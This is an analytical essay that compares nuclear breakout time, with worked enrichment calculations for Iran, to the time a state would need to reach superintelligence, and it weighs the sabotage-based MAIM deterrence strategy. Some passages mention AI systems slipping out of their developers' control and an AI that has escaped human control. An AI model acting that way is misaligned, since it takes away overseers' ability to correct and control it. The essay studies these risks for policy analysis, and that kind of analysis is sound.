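# Nuclear breakout time as an analogy for a sprint to superintelligence

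## How nuclear breakout time is defined and calculated

In nuclear nonproliferation, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, once it decides to. Analysts mostly use the term for states with nuclear latency, which have the expertise, facilities and material to build nuclear weapons quickly but have not built them. The measure became prominent during the talks that led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year, so that other governments could notice a rush for bomb material and respond before it succeeded.

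Similar reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a state might attempt a sprint, an all-out effort to reach it before rivals can react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses that situation and describes a form of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its deterrence chapter does not use the terms "breakout time" or "latency". The comparison is an addition to the paper's argument, and judging it requires knowing exactly what nuclear breakout time measures.

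### What breakout time covers and leaves out

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and uranium was the more accessible route for Iran. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons and most reactors depend on. Power reactor fuel typically contains less than 5%, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb depends on enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium fed into the centrifuges.

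Breakout time ends when the material exists, well before there is a weapon. Iran would still have to convert the gas, cast and machine a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts this work at several months or longer. When the JCPOA talks ended, U.S. intelligence agencies allowed a year for it, assuming Iran could do much of it while the centrifuges were running. Producing the material is arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive part of the project, and it happens in large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas the later work is easier to hide. This is probably why negotiators chose to measure the earlier stage.

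Breakout estimates for Iran also assumed that it would use its declared plants, though the U.S. government long judged a secret plant more likely. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), discusses this "sneak-out" in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He also discusses a "creep-out", in which Iran slowly exceeds its limits without any single alarming step. He points out that the Soviet centrifuge programme ran for years without detection, and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as surprises.

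A breakout estimate also contains no information about intent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) observes that every country has a breakout time, including countries whose leaders don't want a bomb.

### The enrichment calculation

The calculation starts with the IAEA's "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's glossary, reproduced by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and is different from a critical mass. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Belfer Center's guide to the Iran deal, converts it to about 28 kg of uranium metal at 90% enrichment.

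Next comes the effort. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which have the dimension of kilograms but track the work of separating isotopes. As course notes from MIT explain, separative work is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal chain of centrifuges, and so to the energy and capital the task requires. The formula rests on a value function, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

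V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. Physicists chose this function so that a machine's separative power does not depend on the concentration of the material passing through it, as Glaser (2008) shows in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium at 0.72%, and throws away "tails" that still contain 0.3%. Uranium and uranium-235 must both balance, which fixes the feed at

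(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0072 − 0.003) ≈ 213.6 kg

and the tails at 212.6 kg. The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.0072) = 4.856. Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the feed:

(1 × 1.758) + (212.6 × 5.771) − (213.6 × 4.856) ≈ 192 SWU

Producing 28 kg takes about 5,400 SWU. The JCPOA let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they deliver 4,554 SWU a year, so they would need about 14 months to produce 28 kg.

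These inputs agree fairly well with the technical literature. Glaser's simulation of linked cascades (the chains in which centrifuges operate) needs 165 SWU per kilogram, but it leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails. The formula gives 169 for those tails. Heinonen uses a round 5,000 SWU per bomb. The choice of tails matters because a state in a hurry can save work by using more uranium. At Glaser's 165 SWU per kilogram, the same machines finish in about 12 months but use nearly 8 tonnes of natural uranium, compared with 6 in the first calculation.

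The output of each centrifuge is less certain. According to the Washington Institute, the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year per IR-1 when assessing the deal, while Iran assumed 0.66. Iran's figure would lengthen the 14-month breakout time to 19 months. Glaser estimates 2 to 3 SWU a year for the Pakistani P-1 design on which the IR-1 is based. At 2.5 SWU, breakout would take five months, but Iran's machines had never come close to that output in operation.

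Analysts also disagree about how much material a bomb requires. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an earlier proposal to cut the significant quantity for weapons-usable material by a factor of about eight, which would reduce the 14 months to less than two because time scales directly with mass. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* counters that a state building its first bomb would probably want a margin. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a 16 kg core, about 4,000 SWU after losses and only 0.79 SWU per machine, and arrives at exactly 12 months for 5,060 centrifuges. Its smaller bomb and weaker machines offset each other. Published estimates therefore agree a little more closely than their assumptions justify, and readers should not treat them as accurate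 to the month.

### Why a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time

Most of the separative work is done at low enrichment levels, where the plant has to process a large mass of uranium-238. In the four-step Pakistani design that Glaser analyses, enriching natural uranium to 3.5% takes 68% of the separative work. Going from 3.5% to 20% takes another 23%, from 20% to 60% about 7%, and from 60% to 90% only 2%. A state that holds enriched uranium has already done the early part of this work, and may have done it openly for a civilian purpose.

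The table applies the formula to the same 5,060 centrifuges at 0.9 SWU a year and the same 28 kg of product. Richer feeds also have richer tails, since a state with a large enough stock can discard that material.

| Starting material | Uranium in tails | Feed needed (kg of uranium) | SWU needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.72% | 0.3% | 6,000 | 5,400 | 14 months |
| 3.5% | 0.72% | 900 | 1,500 | 4 months |
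| 20% | 3.5% | 150 | 290 | 3–4 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 50 | 63 | 5 days |

These figures are idealized. Real cascades need new piping or a change of operating mode, and Glaser finds that a cascade takes one to four days to settle after its feed changes. Such delays hardly matter over 14 months but could double the five days in the bottom row. The table still shows why Glaser considers a breakout from natural uranium the less credible case and recommends keeping stocks of enriched hexafluoride small.

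### How the 2015 limits added up to a year

Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them enriching uranium. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz put its stock of low-enriched uranium at almost 12,000 kg of hexafluoride equivalent. In his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, Moniz (2015) gave the breakout time as two to three months and said the deal would raise it to at least a year for at least ten years. Secretary of State John Kerry had made a similar promise during the talks, saying the breakout time would rise from "about two months" to at least a year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

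The main limits were these:

- 6,104 installed centrifuges, all of the oldest type, with 5,060 enriching at a single plant, Natanz, for ten years;
- a stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years;
- enrichment no higher than 3.67%, also for 15 years.

None of these limits alone would have produced a one-year breakout time. With the centrifuge limit but an ample stock of 3.5% uranium, the table gives four months. With the stockpile limit but all of Iran's roughly 18,500 IR-1s running, breakout takes about three months. With both limits in force, Iran would have had 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. That is less than a quarter of what one bomb requires, and making up the rest from natural uranium would have brought the total time to just under 12 months. The other two limits depend on the limit on enrichment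 level, because 300 kg of hexafluoride at 20% would have been enough for a bomb in under a month.

The agreement also restricted research on better centrifuges, because Iran would need far fewer of them to do the same enrichment. Heinonen rates the second-generation IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so about a thousand of them could match all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. The deal put the centrifuges that Iran took out of service in storage under IAEA seal. The political scientist Alan Kuperman objected that Iran would bring these spares back in a breakout. Brookings replied that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 centrifuges in a year, that hasty installation tends to wreck them, and that inspectors could hardly miss 13,000 extra machines.

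Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later wrote that the goal of the one-year breakout time was to allow enough time "to generate an international response" (quoted in an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service report). A State Department official told the same researchers that breakout time was a useful way to structure the technical negotiation and also helpful in "selling it politically". The year was therefore a judgement about how fast governments can act, expressed in a unit centrifuge engineers could use. It was also temporary, as *Uranium* expected breakout time to start shrinking after year ten. Contributors disagreed about year 15, with some expecting two to three months and others a few weeks.

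### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, but Iran was still observing the limits in January 2019, when the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, estimated breakout time at close to a year. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) tracks the early part of the decline in breakout time, and the later figures come from U.S. officials.

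| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015, before the limits | 2–3 months | Moniz |
| Under the JCPOA | At least 12 months | Moniz |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency, in Congressional Research Service |

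Iran's breakout time fell from months to a week, as the enrichment table would suggest for a country with better centrifuges and a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%. This change could not be fully reversed, because even if Iran diluted its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, its engineers would keep what they had learned. Eric Brewer, formerly of the National Intelligence Council, warned in CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that this knowledge might make long breakout times unachievable. State Department officials accepted that a return to the JCPOA limits would give a breakout time of less than a year.

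Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb in a week, but the Arms Control Association estimates that it would have needed up to six months to build warheads. Critics object that the short figure, quoted alone, makes the danger look more immediate than it was and can be used to justify military action. They add that a single untested bomb is a poor reason to break out, because it invites attack without giving much protection. A state that wanted several bombs would need more material and more time, though by November 2024 Iran had enough uranium for more than a dozen if it were enriched further.

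Iran's record also suggests that a short breakout time does not necessarily lead to a breakout. During the talks, the Crisis Group noted that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without prompting it to build a weapon. In 2025, when the breakout time was less than a week, U.S. intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building one.

Scholars of latency argue that a state may stop at the threshold because the capability is useful even if the state never builds a weapon. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state can extract concessions by threatening to advance its nuclear program. It needs enough capability to make the threat believable, but not so much that others no longer believe it will stop if they make concessions. Iran's breaches after 2019 fit this pattern for a time. Its officials announced them to the IAEA in advance and offered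 to reverse them in exchange for sanctions relief. Matthew Fuhrmann finds in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that latency can deter adversaries and bring influence, but can also provoke arms races and preventive attack.

### Breakout time against reaction time

A breakout time of a year is long or short only by comparison with what outsiders have to do in it. Reaction time is the time rivals need to detect the attempt, decide what to do and act. They can intervene before the material is ready only if

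breakout time > reaction time

Heinonen made nearly the same comparison in March 2015, when he divided the available time into "detection time and action time". If Iran did not hide a violation, he expected the IAEA to detect it within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two before taking formal action. With concealment, analysing environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round with Iran's explanations at least another month. He thought that would leave three or four months to act.

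Others thought even a year was too short. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a *Washington Post* article by Heinonen, former CIA director Hayden and Middle East scholar Takeyh, goes through the response step by step. American agencies could spend months validating the evidence. The IAEA would then negotiate with Iran over access, which could take months more, and the Security Council would have to agree on a response. New sanctions would come last and would take time to have an effect. At a hearing in December 2014, a U.S. senator concluded that by the time the alarm was raised, the only option left would probably be military.

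The Crisis Group argued instead that if the United States could launch air strikes within days, 6, 12 and 24 months of breakout time hardly differ in practice. Both arguments can be right, because they assume different responses. A government prepared to bomb on its own evidence can react quickly, while a coalition that wants proof, a vote and economic pressure first needs longer. The one-year standard makes most sense for such a coalition. The standard also depended on inspection. A year after the deal, a witness argued in Senate testimony, published by the Center on Global Energy Policy, that closer monitoring would leave nearly all of the breakout time for a response.

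By March 2022 the inequality no longer held for that kind of response. A breakout time of a week is shorter than the three to four weeks that Heinonen allowed for detection and a decision by the IAEA's board, even without concealment. To act before Iran had the material, outsiders would have had to act within days, or before Iran decided to break out.

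## The case that rivals could stop a sprint to superintelligence in time

By 2022 outsiders could no longer count on stopping an Iranian breakout once it had begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more confident about stopping a sprint to superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it finishes, because rivals would have strong reasons and many ways to do so. As in the Iranian case, this assumes that reaction time is shorter than the sprint. They also think that a state that understood this would be less likely to start a sprint.

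### Why rivals would not wait

The argument is that a sprint would threaten other states whether it succeeded or failed. If the sprinting state succeeded and kept control of its AI, it might gain one of two kinds of military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lesser kind "subnuclear dominance". The state might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure in a single attack, while its rivals' nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents too, perhaps because AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or because missile defences became good enough to stop retaliation. Superintelligence would also speed up all later military research, so rivals could not prepare for any one weapon.

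If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the likely result of an all-out attempt to automate AI research with existing safeguards. They contrast the double-digit risk that officials might accept in a race with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even allies would have reason for alarm. Iran's neighbours faced no comparable danger, since a failed breakout would have left them no worse off.

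The first half of the argument assumes that a lead in AI converts into overwhelming power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes doubts that this would happen automatically. A state would have to find valuable tasks that its AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. But the report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide variety of tasks but is less capable than superintelligence. Rivals might also act because they feared a monopoly, without waiting to learn whether one was possible.

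Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as precedents for acting on such fears. Neither attack took place, so the precedents are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out.

### Intelligence recursion

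The route by which Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could pull far ahead is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research and development in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. They ask the reader to suppose that a developer has one AI capable of world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and makes 10,000 copies of it. In raw labour, that is

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 human researchers

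Their cautious case is that AI progress would be ten times faster overall, enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. They do not assume it would be a million times faster, because experiments would still take time and chips, and a million researchers would often duplicate each other's work.

Even with that figure, rivals that delay would fall far behind. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and moves at ten times the ordinary pace, while its rival doesn't speed up. The lead then grows by nine months' worth of progress every month. After three months it is 33 months, and after a year it is nine and a half years. Hendrycks and Khoja give roughly this answer to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. A small lead matters little at ordinary speed, but it may determine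 who starts a recursion first.

Starting a recursion is the closest counterpart to deciding to break out. In both cases, a state begins using means it already has to move quickly towards something its rivals cannot accept. Hendrycks and Khoja treat recursion as a redline, an activity that would clearly justify disruption.

A recursion differs from a nuclear breakout in two ways. First, inspectors could measure the enrichment level of Iran's uranium, whereas a recursion begins when people drop out of the research, which may happen gradually because AI already assists with it. Second, a company could start a recursion without the government order that a nuclear breakout would require. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning a recursion.

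### Why a project would be visible and vulnerable

Rivals can stop a sprint only if they can find it and damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do both, mainly because the most advanced AI depends on enormous datacenters. These hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware, give off a great deal of heat, and are visible to satellites. A U.S. congressional commission has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine it as a compound in the American desert and argue that China would quickly notice it. Many of the researchers the project needed would also be Chinese nationals.

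Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" and conclude that a well-resourced state could obtain the labs' information. They add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years.

A state might try to protect its datacenters by building them deep underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, construction would take three to five times as long as on the surface, adding several years, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it later to hold ten times as many chips would be nearly impossible. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The deterrence chapter gives no calculation behind the ranges for cost and time, so they are best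 read as informed guesses. If they are roughly right, burying a project would give rivals years of warning.

In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing fires and cutting power. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private datacenters in military history. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that such buildings are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The strikes are good evidence that datacenters are physically exposed, but weaker evidence that a government would attack one in peacetime, because Iran was already at war and was hitting commercial cloud services in small Gulf states rather than the main AI project of a nuclear power.

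### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which harms a project without revealing that anyone has interfered. Open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply come next, then physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

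They want states to publish the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the opening of a general war. They also recommend building datacenters far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The model for such an agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

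The ladder also affects the timing. The one-year standard for Iran gave a coalition time to gather proof, hold votes and apply sanctions. The lower rungs of the ladder require none of that. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as a matter of routine, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and a project is at risk if any one capable rival finds it intolerable. The condition for stopping a sprint is therefore easier to meet than it was for Iran:

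time from recursion to superintelligence > reaction time of the fastest capable rival

The drawback, raised by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the most nervous government decides when to attack, perhaps on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which is meant to reduce it through agreed signals and inspection. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because encouraging states to prepare sabotage could also make a hasty attack easier.

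Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that ignores the threat and is attacked loses about as much as it would by giving up its project, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if no attack comes, the threat forces the state to spend money and effort on protection. If rivals tie their threats to recursion in particular, developers also have a reason to choose slower and safer methods. The aim is to hold off a destabilizing project "for some years" while states work out something more stable.

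### How the parts of the analogy line up

MAIM's proponents make some of the nuclear comparisons, but the idea of a breakout time for AI depends on others that they don't make.

| Nuclear case | AI counterpart | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment programme | Covert sabotage of AI training | Hendrycks and colleagues |
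| Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| U.S. preemption of Iran's programme | Sabotage of a sprint | Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Nuclear latency | A large AI programme | Added here |
| Decision to break out | Start of a recursion | Added here |
| Enough material for one bomb | Superintelligence | Added here |
| Breakout time | Time from recursion to superintelligence | Added here |

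Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium because both are physical, hard to produce and possible to track. They also argue that computing power largely determines what an AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. The comparison mainly supports their proposals for keeping chips away from terrorists and smugglers.

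For estimating time, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because a bomb uses up its uranium but a chip can be reused after a training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the amount of computation, just as multiplying the number of centrifuges by their rate of output and running time gives the amount of separative work. The counterpart of a stockpile of enriched uranium would then be the trained models and research results a developer already has. These can be copied, unlike uranium, and they contain work already done, often for civilian purposes, which shortens what remains.

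A country with a large AI programme is in a position similar to nuclear latency, since it has expertise, equipment and past work but hasn't yet produced what its rivals fear. The analogy is weakest at the end point, because the IAEA could start its calculation from 25 kg of uranium-235, but nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires. Without that figure, an analyst who has counted a country's chips still can't estimate how many months the country would need to build superintelligence.

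### From retaliation to preemption

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, and critics have compared the two. Wildeford and Delaney argued that sabotage lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither, because it relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. They compared MAIM instead to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

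This makes their argument much more like one about breakout time, because a threat to preempt works only if there is enough time to carry it out. But the Iranian precedent fits their argument poorly. When the strikes of June 2025 took place, Iran's breakout time was under a week and U.S. intelligence assessed that it was not building a weapon. The attackers struck a latent capability without waiting for a breakout to begin.

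If governments applied the same reasoning to AI and expected a recursion to be short, they might attack a large AI programme before one began. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take "months to years", which would give states time to wait for one to start before acting. They accept that states might need earlier redlines with wider safety margins if a recursion proved too quick. Earlier redlines would leave more time to respond but would put more ordinary AI development under threat.

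Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both do, so the more severe steps on the escalation ladder are far more dangerous between them. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will shift as officials come to see a bid for superintelligence as a grave escalation, possibly an act of war. Rehman and colleagues regard the threat of sabotage itself as "unilateral and coercive".

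### Strikes in the policy debate

The idea of stopping a rival's AI project by force has spread beyond the people who proposed MAIM. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Mark Beall called talk of bombing datacenters irresponsible and warned that it was "taking hold in capitals around the world", though he did not name them. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) placed military preemption at one end of the American debate over AGI and a government crash programme to build it at the other.

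Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, went further in the CNAS report of August 2026. Its executive summary recommends a simulation to explore when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project, along with better tracking of the inputs to AGI and diplomatic channels with China. It does not mention strikes. Press coverage in September focused on the harsher options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems, and on possibly bombing datacenters with conventional weapons. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes himself considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He is asking the government to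 plan for them, which is a smaller step than the headlines imply.

The report still drew a hostile reaction in China. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), accused it of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure and of pushing technological competition towards war. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that it deters the other. The Guancha article suggests that a Chinese audience may take the same message as a plan for aggression, although one article is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

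In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They propose to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage, so if governments followed their advice, sabotage would be slower or less effective, and rivals would need to start it earlier.

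## The case that a sprint would be too fast or too well hidden

Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals could reliably notice a sprint and stop it in time. A recursion might be over within weeks, and it might look like ordinary AI research while it lasted.

### How long a recursion might take

David Abecassis makes the argument from speed in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. He writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Borrowing the nuclear term, he describes a very short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive weapon, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He thinks rivals who wait until AI is capable of recursion have almost no margin for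 error.

Hendrycks and Khoja take Abecassis to mean that going from recursion to superintelligence would take "days to weeks", and answer that most projections put it at months to years. Neither side offers a calculation. Abecassis's essay contains no figure in days or weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't name the projections. In an earlier post, which Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion "would likely take months". Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also gives months to years, but as a middle case between extremes. It lists Hendrycks and Khoja's essay among its main sources, so it is hardly independent support for their figure.

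The shorter estimates are no better founded. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for a takeoff in "minutes, hours, or days". Bostrom was describing a fast takeoff, not predicting one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month". Altman's sentence begins with "if", and the two periods imply different speed-ups, tenfold and 120-fold.

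### An illustrative calculation

The disagreement is easier to judge with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose that superintelligence is five years away at the ordinary pace of progress, and that a recursion multiplies that pace by a constant factor. Then

time from recursion to superintelligence = years of ordinary progress needed / speed-up

At a tenfold speed-up, which is the cautious case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, five years of progress takes six months. At a hundredfold speed-up it takes about 18 days.

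The table compares these times with three reaction times. One week is a guess at how fast a government could react with good intelligence and a cyberattack already prepared. The other two come from Heinonen's estimates for Iran, which were up to four weeks for inspectors to detect an open violation and their board to respond, and at least three months to confirm a concealed one.

| Speed-up | Length of recursion | Time left after 1 week | Time left after 4 weeks | Time left after 3 months |
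|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 months | 25 weeks | 22 weeks | 3 months |
| 20 times | 3 months | 12 weeks | 9 weeks | None |
| 100 times | 18 days | 11 days | None | None |

Even a slow coalition has time to act if AI progress speeds up tenfold, but at a hundredfold only a state that has already prepared its attack and is willing to launch it on early evidence has time. The starting distance matters as much as the speed. If superintelligence were only one year of ordinary progress away, a tenfold speed-up would reach it in about five weeks.

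A constant speed-up is also a simplification, since in a recursion each generation of AI may be better at research than the last. If the speed-up started at 10 and doubled after each year's worth of progress, the five years of progress would take about ten weeks. The first year's worth would take 36 days and the fifth only two, so rivals who noticed late would have far less than ten weeks to respond. If research instead became harder, and the speed-up fell from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and finally 2, the same progress would take 14 months. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have modelled whether such feedback could sustain itself, in work described in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

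### Why there is no enrichment formula for AI

The equation above has the same form as the enrichment calculation for Iran, which divided the required work by the centrifuges' yearly output, but nobody knows either number for AI.

The work required is unknown partly because superintelligence has no agreed threshold. Delaney argues that nothing special happens on the day one country reaches it, because only the gap in capability between rivals counts. AI research also has no standard unit of work like the SWU. The amount of work in a "year of ordinary progress" can vary, since the discoveries needed near the end may be much harder or much easier than those at the start.

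The rate of work is uncertain even for AI that assists human researchers. METR (2026) cites two estimates of how much more productive AI makes researchers, both based on the researchers' own reports. Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model gives about four times, and METR's own research gives about two times. Both sources urge great caution. Experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very difficult to run accurately, and most tests of AI agents on research problems lack a good human baseline.

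Output alone doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates from this that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. All these figures also describe people working with AI, so they are a poor guide to a recursion in which no people take part, much as a laboratory that separates isotopes by hand would be a poor guide to a centrifuge plant's output.

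### Evidence on the current pace

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusually direct evidence of how quickly its models are improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

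At the new rate, loss falls as much in one year as it would have in seven at the old rate. People were still directing the research when the rate changed, so a large acceleration does not require recursion. The change also makes the worked example's unit, a "year of ordinary progress", unreliable, because a year measured before February 2026 contains much less progress than one measured after it.

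The result does not mean that AI research as a whole is going seven times faster. A LessWrong reply in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the jump came from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up its pretraining, then applying two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, part of the jump is catching up and will not continue. The fit after February also covers less than a year.

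Loss has another limit as a measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could improve its reinforcement learning without its loss changing. But broader measures also suggest acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to models trained to reason at length.

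*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but sees a growing gap between performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and performance on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use tasks that are easy to check. When Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If deciding what to investigate remains a human strength, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is further off than those evaluations imply, and it might start slowly.

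They also argue that the pace of AI's effects on society depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still took years. For a sprint, this suggests that rivals might have time left after superintelligence existed, because the leading state would still have to build weapons and train forces to use them. That delay would offer less protection against the dangers that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues, because a cyberweapon needs no factory and an AI that had escaped human control would not have to wait for its developer's institutions to adapt.

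### Whether a lead of a few months matters

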